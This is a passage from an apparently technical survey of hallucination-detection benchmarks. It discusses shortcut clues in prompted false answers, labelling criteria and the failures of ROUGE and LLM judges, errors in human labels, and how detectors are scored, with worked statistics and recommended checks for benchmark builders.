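| SelfCheckGPT (repeated sampling) | 0.43 | 0.56 | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| Variance of activations across samples | 0.69 | 0.27 | 0.82 | 0.78 |

The baseline also reached 0.89 on the legal questions and 0.71 on MedHallu, so its scores on the four datasets with answers in the prompt range from 0.69 to 0.98. DRIFT looks far better than SAPLMA on HaluEval, but the two are level on HaluBench.

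The most direct evidence for the argument comes from a second run on HaluEval, in which the model answered the questions freely and DRIFT's AUROC fell from 0.96 to 0.62. The freely written answers also contain different errors, which may be harder to detect and could explain some of the drop.

Hussain and Kantarcioglu also report that the baseline explains 81% of the variation in the detectors' AUROC on the four datasets with answers in the prompt ($R^2 = 0.81$), but only 8% on the other two. The 81% doesn't fit their own table of scores. The baseline has one value per dataset, so it can only explain variation between datasets, which is about 5% of the variation in the 88 scores on these four. Detectors also differ widely on the same dataset, with scores on HaluEval ranging from 0.43 to 1.00. The figure of 0.81 may come from a smaller group of detectors with high scores.

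Other numbers in the paper conflict. A diagram puts the baseline at about 0.50 on freely generated answers, while the table gives 0.77 for HaluBench. The text puts every detector between 0.43 and 0.57 on RAGTruth, but the table lists one at 0.78 and another at 0.39. The experiments also cover only English and open models.

More fundamentally, the baseline needs the reference answer, which a detector in use doesn't have. Its 0.98 on HaluEval therefore casts doubt only on tests that include the reference in the detector's input. In Li and colleagues' main test, the detector gets one answer at a time. When they also supplied the right answer for comparison, ChatGPT's accuracy on question answering fell from 62.6% to 49.2%, so a prompted judge didn't benefit from the clue that a trained probe can apparently use. PARALLAX is good evidence against training probes on prompts that contain both answers,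 but it doesn't show whether HaluEval's false answers are recognisable on their own.

### Natural errors can carry clues too

RAGTruth's three tasks are answering questions from passages, summarising news and describing businesses from structured data. Dubanowska and colleagues found that 86% of Llama 2 7B's business descriptions contained hallucinations, compared with 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. They then tried a rule that flags every business description and nothing else.

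The rule works because the tasks have different error rates. If each task supplied a third of the answers, the rule would catch 47% of the hallucinated answers and wrongly flag 12% of the correct ones, for an AUROC of 0.67. On the real test set, it reached 0.71. SAPLMA scored 0.70 on the same data, and ReDeEP, a more complex detector that measures how much a model relies on the supplied text, scored between 0.73 and 0.75.

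ReDeEP's results by task suggest that it benefits from the same difference. The version with an overall AUROC of 0.73 had only 0.64 on questions, 0.58 on summaries and 0.40 on business descriptions. A simple probe could also identify the business descriptions perfectly from the model's activations, so any detector that uses those activations has access to this information. The clue comes from pooling RAGTruth's tasks, not from any single item. Reporting each task separately, as Niu and colleagues did when they introduced the dataset, removes it.

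Dubanowska and colleagues also tested whether detectors trained on RAGTruth work on new data. They had models answer questions from SQuAD, a set of reading-comprehension questions about Wikipedia articles. They then used Llama 3 70B to label the answers by comparing them with reference answers. Five detectors that had scored between 0.70 and 0.80 on RAGTruth scored between 0.48 and 0.55 on SQuAD.

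The pooled tasks inflate the first set of scores, so the fairest comparison is between SQuAD and RAGTruth's question-answering task. The AUROC of a logistic regression on activations fell from 0.69 to 0.51 in that comparison. The labels also changed from human annotation to an LLM judge, but this can't fully explain the drop, because detectors trained on one RAGTruth task and tested on another, with human labels throughout, still had an AUROC of only 0.45 to 0.65.

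These experiments tested detectors that use activations, so the results may not apply to claim checkers or LLM judges. For activation classifiers, a high score on held-out items from the training benchmark is weak evidence that they will work elsewhere.

### Confident errors from the training data

Some false answers are hard to detect because they follow a pattern that the model learned correctly. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, studied this with 20,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer. A person's surname determined an attribute with probability $\rho$, the strength of the link between them, and otherwise the attribute was random.

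They trained small language models on texts about 10,000 of these people, then asked the models for the birthplaces of 2,000 of them and of 2,000 people who didn't exist. They created the nonexistent people by changing the middle names of real entries and keeping the surnames. Any birthplace given for a nonexistent person counted as a hallucination. The detectors included token-probability methods, an attention score and a probe. Some detectors separated the two groups well at $\rho = 0$, but their AUROC fell sharply as $\rho$ approached 0.9.

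At $\rho = 0.9$, the surname gives the right birthplace for at least nine people in ten, so the model can apply this rule with the same confidence whether or not the person exists. At $\rho = 0$, the model has to have memorized each person's birthplace, which it can't have done for someone who wasn't in its training data.

Wang and colleagues also prove a version of this in a simplified mathematical setting with answers of $+1$ or $-1$. Where the correlation holds, the answer follows it 99% of the time, so a model that has learned the correlation gives an average prediction of $\pm(0.99 - 0.01) = \pm 0.98$ even for cases not in its training data. Any detector that flags predictions whose absolute value is below a fixed threshold will miss these predictions if the threshold is less than 0.98.

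To see whether the same thing happens outside the laboratory, they used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, with GPT-5, DeepSeek V3 and two smaller open models. They estimated the association between the entities in a question and those in the model's answer from Wikipedia:

$$J = \frac{\text{articles that mention both}}{\text{articles that mention either}}$$

One question was which academic society elected the computer scientist Sarita Adve in 2020. The right answer is the American Academy of Arts and Sciences, but the model named the Association for Computing Machinery. That association has a $J$ of 0.0785 with "computer scientist", about eight times the academy's 0.0099.

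Wang and colleagues sorted the answers into five groups by $J$. In groups with stronger associations, models rated their answers as more certain and repeated them more consistently over ten runs. On the two smaller models, every detector they tried did worse as $J$ rose, and most were barely better than chance in the group with the highest $J$. This evidence is weaker than that from the experiment with invented people, because a high $J$ can reflect a true connection as well as a misleading one, and the five groups may differ in other ways, such as how famous their subjects are.

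A benchmark builder needs to know whether prompted errors resemble these confident mistakes. Urraca was Afonso II's wife, so her name often appears near his, and a model that calls her his mother may be following that association. If a builder had replaced Dulce with a random queen, token-probability methods would probably catch the error more easily, and they would look better than they are. Computing $J$ for samples of natural and prompted errors would show whether the two differ.

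### FactCHD without the questions

Chen and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, as a detector on FactCHD, once with both the questions and the answers and once with only the answers. This looks like a test for clues that give false answers away.

| F1 (hallucinated as the positive class) | Single-fact | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set-operation | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 73.16 | 63.34 | 69.92 | 68.18 | 70.66 |
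| Answer only | 39.0 | 10.04 | 9.24 | 9.52 | 30.48 |

They concluded that a detector needs the question, which is surely right for an answer such as "In March 1954". But these scores can't show that FactCHD's answers contain no clues to whether they are false.

FactCHD has roughly equal numbers of true and false answers, so a coin toss would get an F1 of about 50. Scores near 10 are far below that, and if the balance holds within each pattern, the detector almost certainly called nearly every answer factual. F1 then collapses whether or not there are clues. Here are three imaginary detectors on 500 false and 500 true answers:

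| Detector | False answers flagged | True answers flagged | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flags a few answers at random | 28 | 28 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Uses a strong clue, with a very high threshold | 26 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.10 |
| Uses the same clue, with a lower threshold | 450 | 50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The first two detectors have the same F1, although one provides no information and the other could separate most of the answers with a lower threshold. AUROC would distinguish them, and precision and recall would help, but Chen and colleagues report only F1 for this test.

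At least some of FactCHD's false answers probably do contain clues that give them away. The one about Chris Paul and Franklin Roosevelt, for example, contradicts itself. The score also falls much less on the single-fact answers, many of which are FEVER claims that a detector can judge in isolation, from knowledge or from clues in the wording.

### Checks to run before release

Four inexpensive checks would find most of the clues described here.

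1. Train a classifier on the answers alone and measure its AUROC on held-out answers. It should be a simple program that counts words and short phrases, because a language model may know the facts. BERT's 69.6% on FactKG's one-hop claims, without any evidence, could reflect either clues or knowledge. All the answers about one subject should go in the same part of the data, so that the classifier can't memorise them. With 1,000 true and 1,000 false test answers, guessing gives an AUROC between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of cases, and anything higher deserves a closer look.

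2. Use length as the detector. If every true answer has three words and the false ones are equally likely to have any number from three to eight, length alone has an AUROC of $5/6 + 1/12 \approx 0.92$. A value far below 0.5 is also a clue, since it means that the false answers are shorter. The same test works for any other label attached to the items, such as task or topic, and would have exposed the difference between RAGTruth's tasks.

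3. Measure how many words the answer shares with everything else the detector receives, including the question and any supplied text. Overlap with the reference answer matters only if the reference is part of the input. Overlap with a supplied text can be a legitimate sign of faithfulness, so a high score here doesn't always mean that the benchmark is flawed. The builder should publish it next to the detectors' scores and check whether the detectors still work on the items that the baseline gets wrong.

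4. Test the detectors on errors from a generator that played no part in construction. Other models can answer the same questions as well as they can, and people can label the results. *HalluPeer* includes a test of this kind, with detectors trained on synthetic errors in reviews for one conference and tested on the 1,161 real reviews from another. Twenty errors are too few to compare detectors, however. If a detector catches half of them, the 95% margin on its recall is about 22 percentage points either way, and reducing that to five points would take nearly 400 errors.

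If the first two checks find a clue, the simplest fix is to have one model write both the true and false answers, under the same instructions about length and style, then rerun the checks. If only the fourth check fails, rewriting won't help much, because the prompted errors are probably the wrong kind and the builder needs more natural ones.

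## Deciding which answers are labelled false

Chen and colleagues knew in advance which of FactCHD's graph-based answers should be false, because they had told ChatGPT which ones to get wrong. When hallucinations occur naturally, the benchmark builder has to find out which answers are false, and each wrong label counts against every detector that judges the answer correctly.

Builders usually start from questions with short reference answers and label the new answers in one of four ways:

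- People compare each answer with the reference and look up anything it doesn't settle.
- A program measures how many words the answer shares with the reference, usually with a score called ROUGE-L, and labels low-scoring answers as hallucinated.
- An entailment model, which researchers have trained to decide whether one text follows from another, checks whether the reference implies the answer.
- An LLM judge reads the question, the reference and the answer, and returns a verdict.

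The labeller sees the reference answer, but the detectors under test usually don't.

ROUGE-L is the easiest of these to work through by hand. It finds the longest sequence of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, though not necessarily side by side. If that sequence has $\ell$ words, the answer has $n$ and the reference has $m$, the score is

$$\text{ROUGE-L} = \frac{2\ell}{n+m}$$

*The Illusion of Progress* (Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of how scoring answers by word overlap with a reference fails. Asked when *Pride and Prejudice* was written, a model replied in 12 words that Jane Austen wrote it and it was published in 1813. The reference is just "1813", so the answer scores 2/13 ≈ 0.15. Asked how many episodes a season of *Grey's Anatomy* had, a model replied "23 episodes" when the reference was "24 episodes", which scores 2/4 = 0.5. With a common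 cut-off of 0.3, the correct answer is labelled "hallucinated" and the wrong one passes. When the reference is a single word, any correct answer of six or more words fails, because it scores at most 2/7 ≈ 0.29.

### True details that the reference leaves out

Besides making mistakes, an automatic labeller may measure the wrong property. Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, argue that many labels measure faithfulness to the reference in benchmarks that are supposed to measure factual correctness. In simplified notation, their two criteria are as follows, where 1 means hallucinated:

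$$y_{\text{faith}}(a,R) = \max_{c \text{ in } a}\, U(c,R)$$

$$y_{\text{fact}}(a,R) = \max_{c \text{ in } a}\, \max\big(K(c,R),\, F(c)\big)$$

Here $a$ is the answer, $R$ is the set of reference answers, and $c$ is a claim in the answer. $U$ is 1 if the reference answers don't support the claim, $K$ is 1 if they contradict it, and $F$ is 1 if the claim is a false specific detail. Otherwise each is 0. Under the first formula, one unsupported claim makes the whole answer a hallucination. Under the second, the answer is a hallucination only if it contains a claim that contradicts the reference answers or a false specific detail.

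Suppose the question is who Afonso II's mother was, and the reference answer is "Dulce of Barcelona".

| Answer | Faithfulness to the reference | Factual correctness |
|---|---|---|
| Dulce of Barcelona | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Dulce of Barcelona, the wife of Sancho I | Hallucinated | Not hallucinated |
| Dulce of Barcelona, the wife of Sancho II | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
| Urraca of Castile | Hallucinated | Hallucinated |
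| I'm not sure | Not hallucinated | Not hallucinated |

The criteria disagree only about the second answer. It makes two claims, that Afonso's mother was Dulce and that Dulce was married to Sancho I. The reference supports the first but doesn't mention a husband, so $y_{\text{faith}} = 1$. The second claim is true, and nothing in the reference contradicts it, so $y_{\text{fact}} = 0$. Verbose models often add details like this, so the choice of criterion can affect a large share of the labels.

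Janiak and colleagues treat the third and fifth answers differently. They count a refusal as a hallucination, and their judge's prompt has no rule for a correct answer with a false detail attached, so the judge might well pass the answer about Sancho II.

The second formula still depends on the reference being correct. If a question set names Ollanta Humala as the current president of Peru, a model's correct answer contradicts the reference, so $y_{\text{fact}} = 1$. References can also be incomplete, for the same reasons as sets taken from a knowledge graph. A builder who wants labels for factual correctness therefore has to check the references as well as the answers.

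### One judge, two definitions

To measure how much the criterion matters, Valjakka and colleagues gave three small open models the same 300 questions, drawn about equally from TriviaQA, HotpotQA and TruthfulQA. The models were Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B. One annotator labelled all 900 answers for factual correctness, searching the web where the reference wasn't enough, and found 401 hallucinated and 499 correct. A second annotator independently labelled 300 of the answers and agreed on 271, for a kappa of 0.81.

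They then gave seven LLM judges two main prompts. Under the faithfulness prompt, a hallucination is any claim that the reference contradicts or doesn't support, and judges may not use outside knowledge. Under the factual-correctness prompt, a detail missing from the reference is a hallucination only if it is false. This table shows how four of the judges did on Mistral's answers. The annotator had labelled 147 of these answers correct and 153 hallucinated. Each arrow goes from the result with the faithfulness prompt to the result with the factual-correctness prompt.

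| Judge | Kappa with the annotator | Correct answers flagged | Hallucinations missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.021 → 0.619 | 144 → 40 | 0 → 17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.194 → 0.626 | 117 → 32 | 2 → 24 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.693 → 0.706 | 28 → 24 | 18 → 20 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.278 → 0.218 | 65 → 2 | 43 → 117 |

With the faithfulness prompt, GPT-5.4 flagged 297 of the 300 answers. A builder who used those labels would report a prevalence of 99% instead of 51%, and would have only three answers labelled correct on which to measure false alarms.

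Claude's labels barely changed, but that doesn't necessarily count in its favour. The faithfulness prompt told the judges to ignore outside knowledge, and GPT-5.4 may have followed that instruction more literally. Valjakka and colleagues didn't identify the cause of the difference, and they warn against using it to rank the models. With the factual-correctness prompt, the two judges performed almost equally on the answers from Llama and Gemma, with kappas between 0.76 and 0.78.

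The factual-correctness prompt is also longer and includes a decision tree, so its format alone could have helped. To separate the effect of the criterion from that of the format, Valjakka and colleagues wrote a short and a structured prompt for each criterion and ran all four prompts with GPT-5 mini on the 900 answers.

| | Short prompt | Structured prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness | 0.41 | 0.31 |
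| Factual correctness | 0.71 | 0.74 |

Switching the criterion from faithfulness to factual correctness raised kappa by 0.30 with the short prompts and by 0.43 with the structured ones. Structuring the prompts made little difference to the factual-correctness labels but made the faithfulness labels agree less with the annotator. In another test, removing the extra details from a sample of answers reduced the share of correct answers that the faithfulness prompt flagged from 53% to 23%. The extra details therefore explain much, but not all, of the incorrect flagging.

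A builder can't rely on the prompt alone. All seven judges, including Llama 3 8B, passed a check with six simple cases, one of which was a correct answer with a true addition. But with the same factual-correctness prompt, Llama then missed 117 of Mistral's 153 hallucinations.

The entailment model did worst. Valjakka and colleagues used a version of T5-11B to estimate the probability that each answer follows from the reference, and flagged answers that scored below 0.5. This caught 395 of the 401 hallucinated answers but also flagged 468 of the 499 correct ones, and kappa was at most 0.053 for any of the three models. The short references may be part of the problem. Without the question, the words "Dulce of Barcelona" don't imply that Afonso's mother was Dulce, so a model that applies entailment strictly could reject a correct answer written as a full sentence. Lowering the cut-off to 0.01,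 the best value for each model, raised kappa to between 0.22 and 0.40.

With cut-offs tuned on part of the human labels, ROUGE-L made the opposite mistake in this study, missing 195 of the 401 hallucinations and wrongly flagging only 63 correct answers. The tuned cut-offs were between 0.03 and 0.10, while papers that introduce detectors have typically used 0.3 or 0.5. At those higher values, ROUGE-L flags many more correct answers, so whether it mainly misses hallucinations or mainly flags correct answers depends on the cut-off the builder chooses.

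The 900 labels also have weaknesses. They come from one annotator, and nobody resolved the disagreements with the second. The annotators could use AI tools, which might have brought their labels closer to those of the LLM judges, and Valjakka and colleagues didn't record how often the annotators consulted outside sources. The questions are all in English with short references, and the three models that answered them are small. Of the answers, 258 were cut off by a length limit. With the factual-correctness prompt, GPT-5.4 agreed with the labels less on these answers (kappa 0.56) than on complete ones (0.79). The second annotator's agreement fell less, from 0.83 on complete answers to 0.75.

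None of this casts much doubt on the main result. Kappa rose from 0.021 to 0.619 with the same judge and the same answers, a change far too large to come from one annotator's mistakes.

### Labels that reward detectors for measuring length

For someone choosing a detector, bad labels matter most if they change which detector scores best. To test this, Janiak and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B answer questions from three sets, then labelled each answer twice, once with ROUGE-L at a cut-off of 0.3 and once with GPT-4o mini as a judge. On NQ-Open, a set of real Google searches, ROUGE-L labelled 7.8% of Mistral's answers correct, while GPT-4o mini labelled 39.0% correct.

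To find out which labels were better, three people checked 200 of Mistral's answers. ROUGE's precision was 0.401 and the judge's was 0.736, and both had a recall of 0.957. These figures fit a sample with 70 false answers, where each method catches 67 of them:

| Label source | Answers flagged | Flagged correctly | Flagged wrongly | Kappa with people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 167 | 67 | 100 | 0.142 |
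| GPT-4o mini | 91 | 67 | 24 | 0.723 |

The researchers deliberately included many answers on which the two methods disagreed, so ROUGE would probably do better on a random sample. On the full sets, ROUGE's average precision was 0.63 for Mistral and 0.73 for Llama when the judge's labels were treated as correct.

They then scored six detectors against both sets of labels, and added the length of the answer as a baseline. These are the AUROC values for Mistral on NQ-Open:

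| Detector | ROUGE labels | Judge labels |
|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.934 | 0.634 |
| Effective rank (spread of activations within an answer) | 0.925 | 0.678 |
| Eigenscore (spread of activations across several answers) | 0.873 | 0.669 |
| Perplexity (how improbable the model's words were) | 0.852 | 0.584 |
| Semantic entropy (spread of meanings across several answers) | 0.836 | 0.729 |
| Length-normalised entropy (average uncertainty across several answers) | 0.718 | 0.645 |
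| LogDet (another measure of activations within an answer) | 0.628 | 0.508 |

Among the six real detectors, semantic entropy rises from fourth to first, and perplexity drops from third to fifth. A reader who chose effective rank for its score of 0.925 would have a weaker detector than semantic entropy, at least by the judge's labels. On Llama's answers to the same questions, effective rank falls from first to fourth.

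Janiak and colleagues report that perplexity's score fell by 45.9%, from 0.852 to 0.584, but they divide the difference by the new value. The drop is 31% of the old value. Perplexity's lead over guessing, which scores 0.5, is a more informative measure, and it shrank from 0.352 to 0.084.

The length baseline helps explain why the scores fell. ROUGE labels long answers as hallucinated even when they are right, so any detector that gives long answers higher scores will appear to work. Eigenscore correlated with length at 0.83 for Llama and 0.89 for Mistral, and effective rank at 0.76 and 0.80. Janiak and colleagues also repeated sentences in Mistral's answers, which added no new claims. After four repetitions, an AUROC on NQ-Open rose from 0.852 to 0.964.

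Length is still of some use for detecting false answers, which tended to be longer. Even with the judge's labels, it had an AUROC of 0.634, ahead of perplexity. Some of this may come from the judge's errors. Valjakka and colleagues found that their three best judges disagreed with the annotator on 4–5% of answers of up to 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), but on 18–19% of complete answers of at least 96 tokens. If GPT-4o mini is also less reliable on long answers, and mostly errs by labelling them false, its mistakes would raise the length baseline's score.

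There are two more reasons for caution about the new order. First, all the AUROC values in the paper are 0.5 or higher, even for detectors that barely work, so the researchers may have decided whether high or low scores meant "hallucinated" after seeing the labels. That would make weak detectors look better than they are. Second, some of the gaps are tiny, such as the one between effective rank (0.678) and Eigenscore (0.669), and the judge wrongly flagged 24 answers in the sample of 200. The experiment is strong evidence against ROUGE labels, but it doesn't establish the order of detectors with such close scores.

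A builder can reduce the problem by getting models to answer briefly. Janiak and colleagues found that asking for a brief answer wasn't enough, but putting five examples of short answers in the prompt made the gap between ROUGE and the judge much smaller. With those examples, 20.9% of Mistral's NQ-Open answers counted as correct under ROUGE and 35.8% under the judge.

### Mistakes in human labels

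Human labels contain errors as well. Seo, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying the Verifiers*, looked for them in 1,749 items from 14 existing benchmarks. Each item pairs a document with a statement and is labelled for faithfulness, meaning whether the document supports the statement.

Checking every item by hand would have taken too long, at about four minutes each, so they narrowed the items down in three steps:

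1. Four LLMs checked each statement against its document. The researchers kept the 40% of items on which at least one of them disagreed with the label.
2. An LLM judge with three separate prompts rated the reasoning behind these verdicts. The researchers kept an item only if the reasoning passed all three, which left 344.
3. Two of the researchers examined each remaining item, and they reviewed many of their disagreements in a second round.

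Of the 344 items, 117 had the wrong label, 159 were ambiguous, and in 68 the label was right and the LLM was wrong. The mislabelled and ambiguous items make up 16% of the full set.

In one ambiguous item, the document calls a football team "United" and the statement calls it "the Red Devils". A reader who knows that both are names for Manchester United would probably say the document supports the statement, but another reader could reasonably disagree. Other items are ambiguous because a phrase has two meanings, the document is incomplete, or one text contains a rounded number.

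The researchers corrected the wrong labels, removed the ambiguous items and compared nine systems before and after. MiniCheck, a small model that other researchers had trained specifically to check statements against documents, fell from second place to fifth. These are the top six, by macro F1:

| System | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 (1st) | 86.0 (1st) |
| MiniCheck | 73.4 (2nd) | 81.2 (5th) |
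| o1 | 72.7 (3rd) | 85.4 (2nd) |
| R1-Qwen 32B | 70.8 (4th) | 82.9 (3rd) |
| R1-Llama 70B | 69.7 (5th) | 81.7 (4th) |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 (6th) | 81.2 (6th) |

The detectors in fourth, fifth and sixth place are only half a point apart, which could easily be chance with about 1,600 items. MiniCheck's fall from just above o1 to four points below it is less likely to be chance.

However, Seo and colleagues inspected only items on which an LLM disputed the label, so a wrong label stayed in the benchmark if the LLMs agreed with it. This can favour systems that resemble the LLMs. For example, if 100 labels are wrong and an LLM judges 60 of those items correctly, it disputes those 60 labels and people correct them. It agrees with the other 40, so nobody checks them. Detector A always gives the same verdict as this LLM. Detector B is equally accurate, but its mistakes are independent of the LLM's.

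| On the 100 items | Really right | Scored as right before the audit | Scored as right after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector A | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Detector B | 60 | 40 | 52 |

After the audit, Detector B matches 36 of the 60 corrected labels and 16 of the 40 wrong labels that remain. The audit gives Detector A a lead of 48 items, even though the two detectors are equally good.

Seo and colleagues left the four LLMs that raised the disputes out of the comparison, which removes most of this effect. But some of the effect may remain, because o1 comes from the same company as two of them and R1-Llama is related to a third. Checking a random sample of undisputed items would have shown how many wrong labels the audit missed.

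The same selection makes the scores on the ambiguous items hard to interpret. With the original labels, o1 had a macro F1 of 9.4 on these items, Llama 3.1 8B had 13.5 and MiniCheck had 30.9. Seo and colleagues find it unintuitive that the small Llama model scored higher than o1. But an item entered this group only if an LLM had rejected its label, which partly explains why other LLMs also scored low.

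As detectors improve, a growing share of their apparent errors may be errors in the labels. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) built a detector that searches the web and reads whole documents. They tested it on three older benchmarks and examined the items where it disagreed with the label.

| Benchmark | Disagreements | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| SciFact (scientific claims) | 29 of 188 | In 12, the supplied abstract didn't justify the label. Of the other 17, experts preferred the detector's explanation in 4 and the benchmark's in 6, and couldn't decide on 7. |
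| ExpertQA (answers to experts' questions) | 90 of 200 | 14 were sentences that nobody could verify. From the other 76, experts relabelled a sample of 30 and sided with the detector in 28. |
| Factcheck-Bench (claims by language models) | 36 of 200 | The researchers attributed 32 to label noise. |

One SciFact item labels as true the claim that the gene CHEK2 is not associated with breast cancer. The abstract reports no convincing link between common variants of the gene and the disease, but it mentions a rare mutation that may roughly double the odds of the disease. The claim is therefore too broad for this evidence to justify labelling it true.

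Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues estimate that the detector's real accuracy on SciFact is 94.7%, compared with 84.6% according to the labels. Their estimate is generous because it counts all 12 items with unjustified labels in the detector's favour and assumes that experts would have preferred the detector as often in the seven undecided cases as in the ten they settled. Counting only the four clear wins gives an accuracy of (159 + 4)/188 ≈ 87%. For Factcheck-Bench, the main text gives a corrected accuracy of 93.0%, but removing 32 of 36 errors would make it 98%. This audit also covered only disagreements, so it could raise but not lower the detector's score.

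The ExpertQA result is the most striking because the experts relabelled without seeing the original label or the detector's verdict. However, they could use search engines and language models, and the benchmark doesn't include the original annotators' reasons for their labels. Without those reasons, it is difficult to show that the first label was wrong rather than based on a different reading of the sentence.

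In the same paper, doctoral students checked claims from long AI-written research reports in their own fields. The claims included 143 hidden test claims with known labels, and the students got 60.8% of these right. The researchers had altered 120 of the 143 to make them false, so the score mostly measures how often students noticed a planted error. It doesn't show that they would be wrong about 40% of ordinary claims. Calling every test claim unsupported would have scored 84%.

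The students then reviewed an AI agent's verdict and reasons wherever it disagreed with the current label, and changed the label only if the agent's case was stronger. Each round used a stronger agent, and the students' accuracy rose to 80.4% after one round and 90.9% after three. In the first round, the agent's reasons led them to replace a correct label with a wrong one on only 2.8% of the test claims. The number of claims they had to label fell each round, from 621 at the start to 182 in the last.

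### A procedure for labelling

Suppose the school from the earlier examples has collected 1,000 answers from its history chatbot and wants to label them with an LLM judge.

1. State the criterion before labelling anything. The school wants factual correctness, so a true detail that the reference leaves out is fine, and a false detail makes the answer false even if the main point is right. It also needs a rule for refusals and for references that are out of date. People and the judge should get the same rules, with an example of each difficult case.

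2. Check the judge on a random sample that people have labelled without seeing its verdicts. With 300 answers, of which 240 are correct, a false-alarm rate of 10% has a 95% margin of about four percentage points either way. The miss rate is less certain, because only 60 answers are false. At 20%, its margin is about ten points. Two people should label at least part of the sample, so that the school can compare the judge's agreement with theirs. The sample should include long answers as well as short ones, since agreement tends to fall with length.

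3. Report the direction of the errors as well as kappa. If the judge flags a share $f$ of all answers, wrongly flags a share $u$ of the correct ones and misses a share $v$ of the false ones, the real prevalence is

$$p = \frac{f-u}{1-u-v}$$

With $f = 0.24$, $u = 0.10$ and $v = 0.20$, the prevalence is 0.14/0.70 = 0.20. The judge flags 240 of the 1,000 answers, but 80 of those are correct, and it misses 40 false ones. The formula corrects the overall rate but doesn't identify the 120 mislabelled answers. Before the school uses the labels to compare detectors, people still need to check the flagged answers and at least a sample of the other 760, of which about one in 19 is false. Checking is especially important if one of the detectors is an LLM similar to the judge, because shared mistakes can inflate that detector's score.

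4. Keep disputed items apart. If two careful people still disagree after seeing each other's evidence, the item should go into a separate file with both verdicts and the reasons for them. The school can then score the detectors with and without these items. If a strong detector later disputes a label, someone should review it and publish any change as a new version of the benchmark. Each review should also include a random sample of undisputed items, because otherwise the labels will drift towards the verdicts of whichever detector raised the disputes.

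## Scoring detectors overall and by pattern type

Chen and colleagues published scores for 18 detector set-ups on FactCHD, overall and by pattern type. The scores are out of date, since the models are from 2022 and 2023, but they show how much an overall score can leave out. This table has seven of the set-ups, plus a program that flags every answer.

| Detector | Single-fact | Multi-hop | Comparison | Set-operation | Overall | ExpMatch |
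|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, no examples | 3.57 | 5.49 | 10.53 | 12.61 | 5.77 | 29.41 |
| GPT-3.5, no examples | 55.12 | 59.54 | 16.66 | 55.46 | 52.82 | 24.03 |
| GPT-3.5, four examples | 62.02 | 65.66 | 32.20 | 64.74 | 61.04 | 41.96 |
| GPT-3.5 with search | 69.71 | 69.92 | 44.08 | 74.21 | 68.63 | 42.37 |
| Tuned Llama 2 | 77.41 | 67.70 | 62.27 | 78.68 | 74.73 | 53.71 |
| Tuned Llama 2 with Wikipedia | 77.14 | 69.61 | 66.05 | 78.08 | 75.86 | 54.58 |
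| Truth-Triangulator | 80.97 | 75.01 | 66.27 | 80.87 | 78.15 | 52.52 |
| Flag everything (if half the answers are false) | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 66.7 | – |

The "examples" are solved items in the prompt. The tuned detectors are small open models that Chen and colleagues trained further on FactCHD's training set. Truth-Triangulator combines two of the other detectors, the tuned Llama 2 and GPT-3.5 with search. A version of ChatGPT with extra training takes their verdicts as input and produces the final one.

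### What FactCls and ExpMatch measure

All the columns except the last contain FactCls, which is F1 with "non-factual" as the positive class. Chen and colleagues call it "micro F1", which can also mean a score pooled over both classes. In a two-class task, that pooled score equals accuracy. Llama 2's 5.77 can hardly be an accuracy, because the model would then be wrong about 94% of the time. It makes sense as an F1, since a model that almost never flags anything has very low recall and therefore a low F1.

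ExpMatch scores the detector's explanation by comparing it with FactCHD's reference explanation, the "chain of evidence" that ChatGPT wrote. It divides each explanation into a body, which contains the facts, and the stock phrases before and after it, such as "there is an incorrect conclusion in this query and response". The score is a weighted average:

$$\text{ExpMatch} = \alpha\, S_{\text{body}} + (1-\alpha)\, S_{\text{ends}}$$

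$S_{\text{body}}$ is the F1 score for single-word overlap between the two bodies, and $S_{\text{ends}}$ is the ROUGE-L score for the stock phrases. The body gets most of the weight, and Chen and colleagues report that their conclusions held with $\alpha$ at 0.75 and at 0.8.

Word overlap is a weak test of an explanation because it gives the word that decides whether the explanation is true no more weight than any other. If the reference is "Afonso II's mother was Dulce of Barcelona", the false explanation "Afonso II's mother was Urraca of Castile" shares five of its seven words and scores 2 × 5/14 ≈ 0.71. The true explanation "Sancho I's wife Dulce gave birth to him" shares only "Dulce" and scores 2 × 1/15 ≈ 0.13.

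The published results have the same problem. Of the five models that Chen and colleagues tested without examples, Llama 2 had the lowest FactCls but the highest ExpMatch. Adding four examples to the prompt of text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, raised its ExpMatch from 19.57 to 44.45 but its FactCls only from 50.98 to 52.88. The examples seem to have helped it match the expected layout and phrasing, but helped very little with identifying false answers. The tuned models had an even bigger advantage here, since they had trained on tens of thousands of explanations in ChatGPT's style.

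The reference explanations aren't fully reliable either. *HuDEx* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) trained a detector partly on FactCHD and had GPT-4o grade explanations for factuality on a three-point scale. FactCHD's references averaged 2.25, and the detector's explanations averaged 2.24. GPT-4o also makes mistakes as a judge, but an explanation that perfectly matches the reference can still be wrong.

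It would be better to list the facts that an explanation must contain and check for those. For the question about Afonso, the only such fact is that his mother was Dulce. An LLM judge could check for that fact however it is worded, and people could check a sample of the judge's decisions.

### The score for flagging everything

FactCls needs a baseline too, and the simplest is a program that flags every answer. If a benchmark has $n$ answers and a share $p$ of them are false, this program correctly flags $pn$ answers, wrongly flags $(1-p)n$ and misses none. Its F1 is

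$$F_1 = \frac{2\,tp}{2\,tp + fp + fn} = \frac{2pn}{2pn + (1-p)n} = \frac{2p}{1+p}$$

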